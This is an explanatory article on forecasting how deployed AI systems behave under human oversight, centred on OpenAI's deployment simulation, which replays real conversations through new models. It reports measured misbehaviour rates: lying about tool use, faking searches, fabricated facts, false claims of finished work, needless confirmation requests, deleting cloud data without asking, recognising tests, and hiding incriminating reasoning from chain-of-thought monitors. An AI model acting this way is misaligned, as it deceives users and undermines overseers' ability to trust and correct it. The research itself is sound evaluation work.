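# Forecasting how a deployed AI system behaves once operators and users intervene

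## What is being predicted and who can change it

How a deployed AI system behaves depends partly on the people who write its instructions, approve or refuse what it proposes, stop it halfway, correct its work, change its settings and sometimes withdraw it. Forecasts of that behaviour often start from tests of the model, the trained network that produces the system's responses, and in many of those tests nobody intervenes. The problem is how to use such tests to predict what the system will do in real use.

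A coding agent, for example, is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run commands on a computer. On a cautious setting, it asks for permission before each action. Users can turn these requests off, and many do as they get used to the tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. The longest stretches of unbroken work also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements explain part of it.

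If the model stays the same but its users check it less closely, the number of damaging commands that actually run changes, even though any test of the model alone gives the same result as before.

### Who can intervene

*Deployed behaviour* is what an AI system does in real use, after people have shaped its inputs and accepted, changed or stopped its actions. A *user* gives the system tasks or relies on its output. An *operator* is a person or team that configures or supervises the system and can stop it. The same person is often both. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug is its user, and acts as its operator when refusing its next command. An *institution* is an organisation, such as a developer, hospital, court or agency, whose rules and decisions govern how people use the system. An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the system does or the effects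 of its actions, such as a correction, a refusal, an interruption, a new setting or a withdrawal.

"Operator" has other meanings elsewhere. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act applies the word to providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors, many of whom never supervise a running system. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic uses "operators" for customers who build products on its API and "users" for the people who use those products.

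Institutions can intervene on a larger scale than any single user. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reads each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. For everyone else, the company changed how proposed commands are approved without needing to change the model that proposes them.

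### Before, between and after

Interventions can be sorted by when they act. Before the model responds, people intervene through prompts and settings. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom spent long hours on this stage. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another admitted to leaving the default settings unchanged. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in production and found that 16 let people set boundaries, such as which directories the agent may touch, and 14 let them write policies in advance. Software can enforce a boundary, but the agent itself has to interpret a policy written in plain English, so the policy's effect depends on the model's compliance.

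People can approve an agent's actions or interrupt them between proposal and execution. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent runs. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched closely enough to interrupt an agent midway. They handed over small tasks and checked the results.

After a system has acted, people can still correct the result, roll back to an earlier state, or withdraw the system. Some actions can't be rolled back, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible in this way, but the total number of actions is very large. European law will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can intervene at more than one stage. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text of the AI Act, they must be able to decide not to use the system,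 to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

An intervention at one of these moments can carry over into another. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers supervise coding agents and had them draw their own workflows. They started from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which describes a loop of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Based on the developers' diagrams, they added a stage, "Update Assets", in which a developer turns recurring guidance into something reusable. A correction after Monday's session thus becomes an instruction before Tuesday's. A forecaster who counts only corrections will see them fall and may wrongly conclude that people have stopped caring.

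### Predicting an indicator instead of an output

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out predictability as a research field of its own, offers a notation for systems with people in them. It describes an AI ecosystem, at any given moment, by a tuple (an ordered list) with four members:

$$E = (I, S, U, R),$$

where $I$ is a set of problem instances (a request, a car journey), $S$ the AI systems, $U$ the users, and $R$ the relation that records which instance, system and user came together to produce which output. The outputs $O$ sit outside the tuple for convenience, because each one follows from the rest: $o = s(i,u)$, the system applied to an instance and a user. A further variable, the validity $V$, measures how good the outcome was on some indicator that the forecaster picks, such as correctness, safety or hours of work saved. A predictor takes the history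 up to now and returns a probability distribution for $V$ at a chosen horizon. In the simplest case, with no memory from one request to the next, that is just $\hat p(V \mid i, s, u)$.

This gives a definition of how unpredictable an ecosystem is:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}\big(\hat p(V \mid i,s,u),\, v\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors that a forecaster can use within budget $b$, and $v$ is what happened. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the event, with lower scores better. The rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Unpredictability in this sense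 depends on both the ecosystem and the available predictors, and it need not shrink to zero. If an event has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

The forecaster predicts $V$, not the output $o$. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the "base" problem, which the AI system solves, from the "alt" problem of anticipating whether the solution will be any good. Predicting the output is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting $V$. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a perfectly predictable output, but predicting where it will be wrong requires solving the original classification task. Conversely, a client who orders a marketing speech wants wording nobody could have foreseen, yet a forecaster may still be able to tell whether the speech will be offensive. Likewise, a forecaster for the coding agent only needs to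 predict whether its command will destroy data, not the exact command.

Predictors built within this framework often leave people out. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how well one can predict a language model's scores, restates the formalism with a set of "users or operators" but defines its predictor as a function of the problem instance only. This omission matters little for test questions with a fixed right answer, but much more when the indicator is damage done by an agent under supervision. The formalism itself is also somewhat limited. In $o = s(i,u)$ the user helps produce the output, but a person who looks at the output and rejects it is represented only through the effect on $V$.

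### Harm as a product of three rates

A cruder breakdown gives that person a place:

$$\text{rate of harm} = \text{rate of risky contexts} \times \text{rate of acting badly in them} \times \text{share of bad actions nobody stops}.$$

A setting that keeps the agent away from the production database lowers the first factor, an instruction in the prompt may lower the second, and approval and interruption affect the third.

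In this invented example, a damaging command is a realistic possibility in 1 of every 50 coding sessions, and the model proposes one in 1 of every 20 of those, or 1 per 1,000 sessions overall. If 30% of sessions run without review and reviewers catch 60% of damaging commands in the rest, the share that nobody stops is $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.58$, so 0.58 damaging commands run per 1,000 sessions. A year later, users have become less careful and 45% of sessions run without review, which raises the share to $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.40 = 0.67$. The number of damaging commands that run has risen by more than 15% with the same model, and a baseline forecast (a simple prediction such as "the same rate as last time") would have missed the increase.

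Such a shift matters less when reviewers were catching few problems to begin with. Paid testers in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the same relaxation raises the invented figure from 0.90 to 0.93.

The closest published relative of this breakdown comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, who also multiply three terms:

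$$\text{expected loss} = \text{chance of a failure} \times \text{chance that it leads to harm} \times \text{average severity of that harm}.$$

The middle term depends on the level of automation, which they put on a scale from 0 to 1. Their probability of failure combines the first two factors above. They prove that, if every failure that takes effect does harm, the middle term equals the probability that a failed output gets executed. This is useful because a company can measure execution from its own records, whereas the chance of harm is hard to observe directly. The assumption fails wherever people can undo the action in time.

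The three-factor rate's main omission is severity. It counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as one event each, while the AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Including severity is harder in practice than on paper, as the worked case in Srivastava and Sah illustrates. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah infer a failure probability of 0.98 and calculate that kill switches and human approval would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. But one loss isn't enough to establish how probable it was, and they simply assume that 15% of failures would get past the better oversight.

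The product is exact if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the third factor has to be the share among *bad* actions, not an average over all sessions. People who measure the factors separately tend to use the average. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, but concede that this assumption can fail because heavily automated deployments may get more testing, or may handle so many decisions that they run into more odd cases.

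The evidence suggests that the factors are correlated. On Anthropic's programming interface, people have some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If the model also goes wrong more often on complex tasks, people supervise it least where supervision matters most. If half the invented sessions are simple and half are complex, the model might propose 0.2 damaging commands per 1,000 simple sessions, with 10% of those sessions running without review, and 1.8 per 1,000 complex sessions, with 50% running without review. The averages are still 1 per 1,000 and 30%, and reviewers still catch 60% of the damaging commands in the sessions they review, but 0.68 damaging commands now run per 1,000 sessions instead of 0.58. That increase is slightly larger than the one caused by users relaxing their oversight.

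How often an agent meets risky contexts also depends on the model. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 16 models and hazards planted in the agents' surroundings. Stronger agents came across more of the hazards, presumably because they got further into their tasks. An upgrade could therefore lower the rate of bad behaviour in each risky context but raise the number of risky contexts. People may also check a better model less, or check more after reading an alarming forecast.

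### Response, action and result

"What will the agent do?" can mean three different things, and a forecast that is good for one may be useless for another.

| Target | With the coding agent | Whose behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's response | Whether it proposes a damaging command in a given context | Whoever wrote the prompt and chose the settings |
| The action carried out | Whether the command runs | Also whoever approves, refuses or interrupts |
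| The result a person reaches with the system | Whether the developer ends up with working software, saved time or lost data | Also the user's skill, later corrections and the organisation's rules |

A *model-only forecast* is based on tests or theory of the system, with human behaviour left out or held fixed. It may be enough for the first target, but for the other two it works only while people keep behaving as they did. A *human-inclusive forecast* includes an explicit model of users, operators or institutions, which adds a second source of error.

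Success on one target can hide failure on another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and asked separately about the code the agent writes and the actions it takes. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These figures are self-reported and the sample is not presented as representative of the profession, but the distinction between code and actions does not depend on the percentage. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code, so someone who judges the agent by the quality of the software will count that session as a success.

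Measurements get mixed up in the same way. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile stretch of unbroken work in Claude Code lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, though it does describe a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task, and it comes from a setting with no human interaction and no real consequences. The 42 minutes is the model's own running time, which ends when the model finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

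## Replaying past conversations through a new model

A developer can make a test of a new model more like real use, without showing the model to anyone, by reusing what people wrote to the old one. OpenAI published one such method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. They use the share of new replies that break a given rule to forecast how often the model will break it after release.

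Ordinary safety tests can't measure how often a model will fail in daily use, because testers write the prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or pick ones that made earlier models fail. A 5% failure rate on those prompts could correspond to almost any rate in practice.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. From recent traffic with the current model, Y, draw user messages uniformly at random. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard what follows. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
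2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important finds to the list of tracked categories, then freeze a grader for each category, here a fixed prompt that tells a language model what to flag. The share of flagged responses estimates the *prevalence*, how often the behaviour occurs, usually per 100,000 responses.
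5. If the company releases X, run the same graders on real traffic with X and compare.

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for the responses model X gives to prefixes of past conversations with model Y. For a category $c$, the forecast is $r_c(X \to Y)$, the rate of $c$ among those responses, and the outcome is $r_c(X)$, the rate of $c$ in real traffic once X is in use.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also means the forecast predicts what the graders will flag. A grader that misses half of a model's false claims will do so both times, so the forecast could look excellent even though the predicted and observed rates are both half the true rate.

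### Recorded people

A replayed conversation preserves what people actually contributed before the new model's response, including half-explained tasks and arguments with the previous answer. It doesn't show how users would have reacted to that response, for example by correcting it or asking a follow-up question. The new model also continues from the old model's earlier answers rather than its own.

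The simulation covers two of the three rates that multiply into harm. It takes the rate of risky contexts from the last deployment and measures how often the model acts badly in them, but it omits the share of bad actions that somebody stops. It also omits OpenAI's automatic safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, notes that its estimates cover the model alone and that the company expects lower rates in the actual product. Because the simulation includes human behaviour only as recorded in past conversations, it is a model-only forecast, though its inputs are far more realistic than those of most such forecasts.

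The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, the API and the Codex coding agent.

That still left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cover four deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in their "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. Each forecast needs traffic from a predecessor, so four deployments yield three forecasts. The graders tracked 20 categories, eleven of which concern content, such as hate, disallowed sexual material or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. For misaligned conduct of this sort, the graders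 also read the chain of thought.

### Measuring the miss

The main measure of accuracy is the *symmetric multiplicative error*. For a forecast rate $r_1$ and an observed rate $r_2$, it is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both score 1.5. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appears, the researchers estimate each rate as $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, where $K$ is the number of flagged responses and $N$ the number sampled.

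For their formal tests they used a proper scoring rule instead, the binomial negative log-likelihood:

$$-\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate. It measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. The two measures can disagree sharply, because the likelihood gives much more weight to common behaviours. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2.5 about something frequent can cost more than one that is wrong by a factor of 20 about something rare, and this happened with GPT-5.4.

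The researchers compared the method with two baselines. The first predicts that each category will keep its rate from the previous deployment. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which the company already reports in its system cards. These exist only for disallowed content. To turn failure rates on these prompts into forecasts of real rates, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales in each category, using the three earlier models. Fitting two parameters to three points makes this baseline unreliable. For non-violent wrongdoing, its forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4.

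### Good on direction, no better than last time overall

Deployment simulation is best at predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the adversarially selected prompts correctly predicted 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, for which it predicted a decrease but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

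The gap is a little less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the adversarial prompts concern extremism, where the models had given no unsafe answers to those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counts as wrong. In the ten cases where the test did predict a change, it was right seven times, against nine for the simulation. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the adversarial prompts 16.

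Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of 1.5. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing has changed, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

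The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most informative, because the other two were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcome data on 21 April, so the revised forecasts are *outcome-blinded*, but they depend on a simulation update made after release. The researchers later found and corrected two mistakes in their inputs, both of which had favoured the simulation.

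| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcome-blinded | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The p-values test the average likelihood score, and small values favour the simulation. The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either baseline. After the corrections, the simulation beats the adversarial prompts, though the researchers say this result is no longer confirmatory. The corrected simulation shows no overall gain over the previous rate.

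Some individual categories, in flagged responses per 100,000, show what lies behind these averages:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
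| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low. Fabricated facts, however, hurt the simulation's likelihood score more. The average score favoured the baseline, but it would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and the baseline by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Because the result depends so heavily on single categories, it is weak evidence for either method.

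The simulation had a smaller error than the baseline, which uses the previous rate as its forecast, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation does better in the categories with large changes, where they say accuracy matters. But the baseline is bound to do badly in those categories because it assumes that rates stay the same, and nobody can identify them before release.

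Before release, a developer might have had reason to act on the forecasts in eight GPT-5.4 categories, where the simulated rate differed from the previous observed rate by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulated rate turned out to be closer to the true rate than the previous one was in four of the eight. OpenAI has since found that it works better to compare a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one, so that any bias they share cancels out. The direction forecasts already used this comparison, which probably helps explain why they did so well.

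The audit for new failures has been tested less. The researchers know of only one new kind of misalignment in this traffic, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have caught it in a simulation of that release, but they already knew about it when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new type would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses, and their audit of real traffic found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a type with ten or more examples in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so those need other methods.

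### Blaming the replay or the people

A forecast of this kind can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people write different things to the new model. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, after the fact:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

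The left side is the total forecast error. The last fraction compares GPT-5.4's simulated and real behaviour on its own traffic, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The fraction before it keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the prefixes. These two sources of error can go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software for sampling responses differed from what ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools add to the problem, because a web search today doesn't return what it returned in January.

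This decomposition also gives a rough measure of the error from leaving out people's reactions. Prefixes from the GPT-5.4 deployment contain whatever users did differently with GPT-5.4, such as asking different follow-up questions or bringing new tasks. Swapping in prefixes from the older deployment added error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, which is still larger than the median error of the whole method. This figure also comes from one modest upgrade, observed one to three weeks after release, when people had had little time to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a jump in model capabilities.

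Rates also change while the model stays the same. For the median category, they varied more within a single deployment than between neighbouring deployments, but the categories that moved most varied more between deployments. The researchers sampled prefixes from a wide window and now think the most recent traffic would have been better. The GPT-5.2 prefixes stop at the end of January, almost six weeks before the window in which they measured GPT-5.4. Fresher data might also have improved the baseline, since last week's rate is probably a better guess than the average over a whole deployment.

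The cause of this variation is hard to identify. During a deployment, OpenAI updated its system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments. A change from one week to the next could come from users, the season, or OpenAI's changes to its own product.

### Simulating more than one turn

The obvious way to account for how users would respond to the new model is to continue the conversation with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and "did not find meaningful improvements" in their estimates, but they give no numbers and don't describe the set-up.

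Users' reactions may still matter despite this result. The target was a rate per response, and the graders looked only at the last response. A random sample of real prefixes already contains long conversations in which people pushed back, changed the subject or became attached to the model, so for this target, simulating further turns mostly replaces real human messages with artificial ones. Simulation helps only if the benefit of letting the user react to the new model outweighs the simulated user's errors.

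Other targets depend much more on how the user reacts. Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 responses. If people enjoy the successor more and the average conversation grows from 5 responses to 10, the share of conversations with at least one bad response roughly doubles, from 5 to 10 in 10,000. Even a perfect forecast of the rate per response would not show this increase, or whether a user acted on a fabricated fact or spotted it.

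Emotional reliance is the category where reactions over many turns seem most likely to matter. Its rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast a slight fall. This is at best suggestive evidence that such reactions affected the result. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3, and changed prefixes can account for a factor of at most 2.5 in any category, so the replay environment must also have contributed.

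### When the model recognises a test

Tests of a model alone can also give wrong forecasts because the model may recognise them as tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for real and 0.1% of those it takes for a test, and it recognises nearly every test, the forecast will be about a tenth of the true rate. Starting from real conversations removes most of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test.

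The researchers compared GPT-5.2 in real traffic, simulated traffic and a set of conventional tests. To measure test recognition, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test. They also used one monitor to search the chain of thought for explicit statements that this was an alignment test, and another to search for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

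| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The simulation looks much more like real use than any of the tests do. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and the judge relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also flagged some real conversations in which users were trying out the model's abilities or pasting in their homework. The comparison doesn't show how much of any forecast error came from the model recognizing a test. It does rule out recognition as the explanation for the large forecast errors on GPT-5.4, at least if that model resembles GPT-5.2, because a model that can't tell simulated traffic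 from real traffic has little reason to behave differently in it.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is easy compared with replaying a coding agent's session, which may include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and websites. It is often impossible to recreate all of these as they were. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

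Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could actually run commands that needed only the code. The original session was useful partly because it recorded chance events such as brief service outages, since unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

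To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Reaching 49.5% took eight rounds of improving the simulator and the judge in turn. Matching rates of misbehaviour are stronger evidence than a judge that can't tell the difference, and OpenAI describes the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 as matching "just about, within error bars".

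Nobody supervises the replayed agent, so the result describes what it would attempt if left alone until its turn ended. In deployment, an employee might interrupt it halfway through a long run of commands.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only developers have recent traffic. To see what outsiders could do, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for letting their chats be published. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat replays also correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

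The loss is surprisingly small, given that people wrote the prompts two or three years earlier for much weaker models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked more closely in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using five models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and real rates fell to 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly its real rate, even though nothing like it existed when people wrote those messages.

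The method is least accurate where the way people use AI has changed most. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few involve tools. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. Old conversations seem to represent today's use fairly well when people ask a chatbot questions, but poorly when they give it a task to carry out.

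Outsiders usually can't read the model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. They also had GPT-5.4 judge replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, and GPT-5.4's judgments ranked them in almost the same order as Petri's scores. Sheahan and Carroll note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, and that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary quality rather than serious misalignment.

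### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still publishes such forecasts, but they have been harder to check than to make. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, the company called the method experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases". It forecast, for example, that about 56 of every 100,000 responses would be flagged for harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published three months later, does not compare those forecasts with what happened. OpenAI explains that it had changed its simulation too much for a fair check to be feasible, and promises to make one possible in future. The card's forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 per 100,000, a sixth of the figure in the earlier card. Most of that difference probably comes from the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models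 through the same simulation.

The card reports that the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known behaviour on its own traffic with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This tests the replay environment, but not whether people will use the next model in the same way. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work.

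OpenAI partly checked one forecast in the card against real use. In simulated internal coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, although the card gives no figures for the live increase and doesn't present the forecast as fixed in advance. Some of the prefixes came from employees working with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so these employees were already reacting to the new model. Any developer that uses its models internally before release could collect prefixes this way.

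OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the model's August update, contains no deployment simulation, but it does include a warning about tests that use adversarial simulated users. In those tests, the new version did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no such decline in performance in experiments with real users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts behaviour in internal coding sessions but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but conditions had become less favourable to the method. With Sol as the judge, simulated sessions passed for real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol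 and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Leaving out those tasks works only if the model's awareness shows in its reasoning. The misalignment flags also depend on a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Running the same monitor on real traffic after release wouldn't reveal this, because it would miss the same kind of cases.

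## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test sample

If a failure has probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a failure has a small probability $p$ of occurring in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. A tester therefore needs about $3/p$ trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Running $1/p$ trials gives only a 63% chance.

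Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes data in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has a 9.5% chance of catching a wrong deletion, and raising that chance to 95% takes 300,000 sessions. If all 10,000 sessions pass without a deletion, the tester can rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million sessions a day, the agent will make about 10 wrong deletions daily, but the clean test can't rule out as many as 300.

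Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more trials than seeing it once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million runs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that deployment simulation has the same limit.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of answering it on another try. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They give each query $x$ an *elicitation probability* $p(x)$, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. They then forecast the highest of these probabilities among the queries in a deployment, which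 far outnumber those in a test.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr[p(x) \ge Q(n)] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q(1{,}000)$ but not for $Q(100{,}000)$. To get there, the researchers convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. They assume that among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

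$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives the forecast (the paper prints the first formula with $-b$, a sign slip):

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

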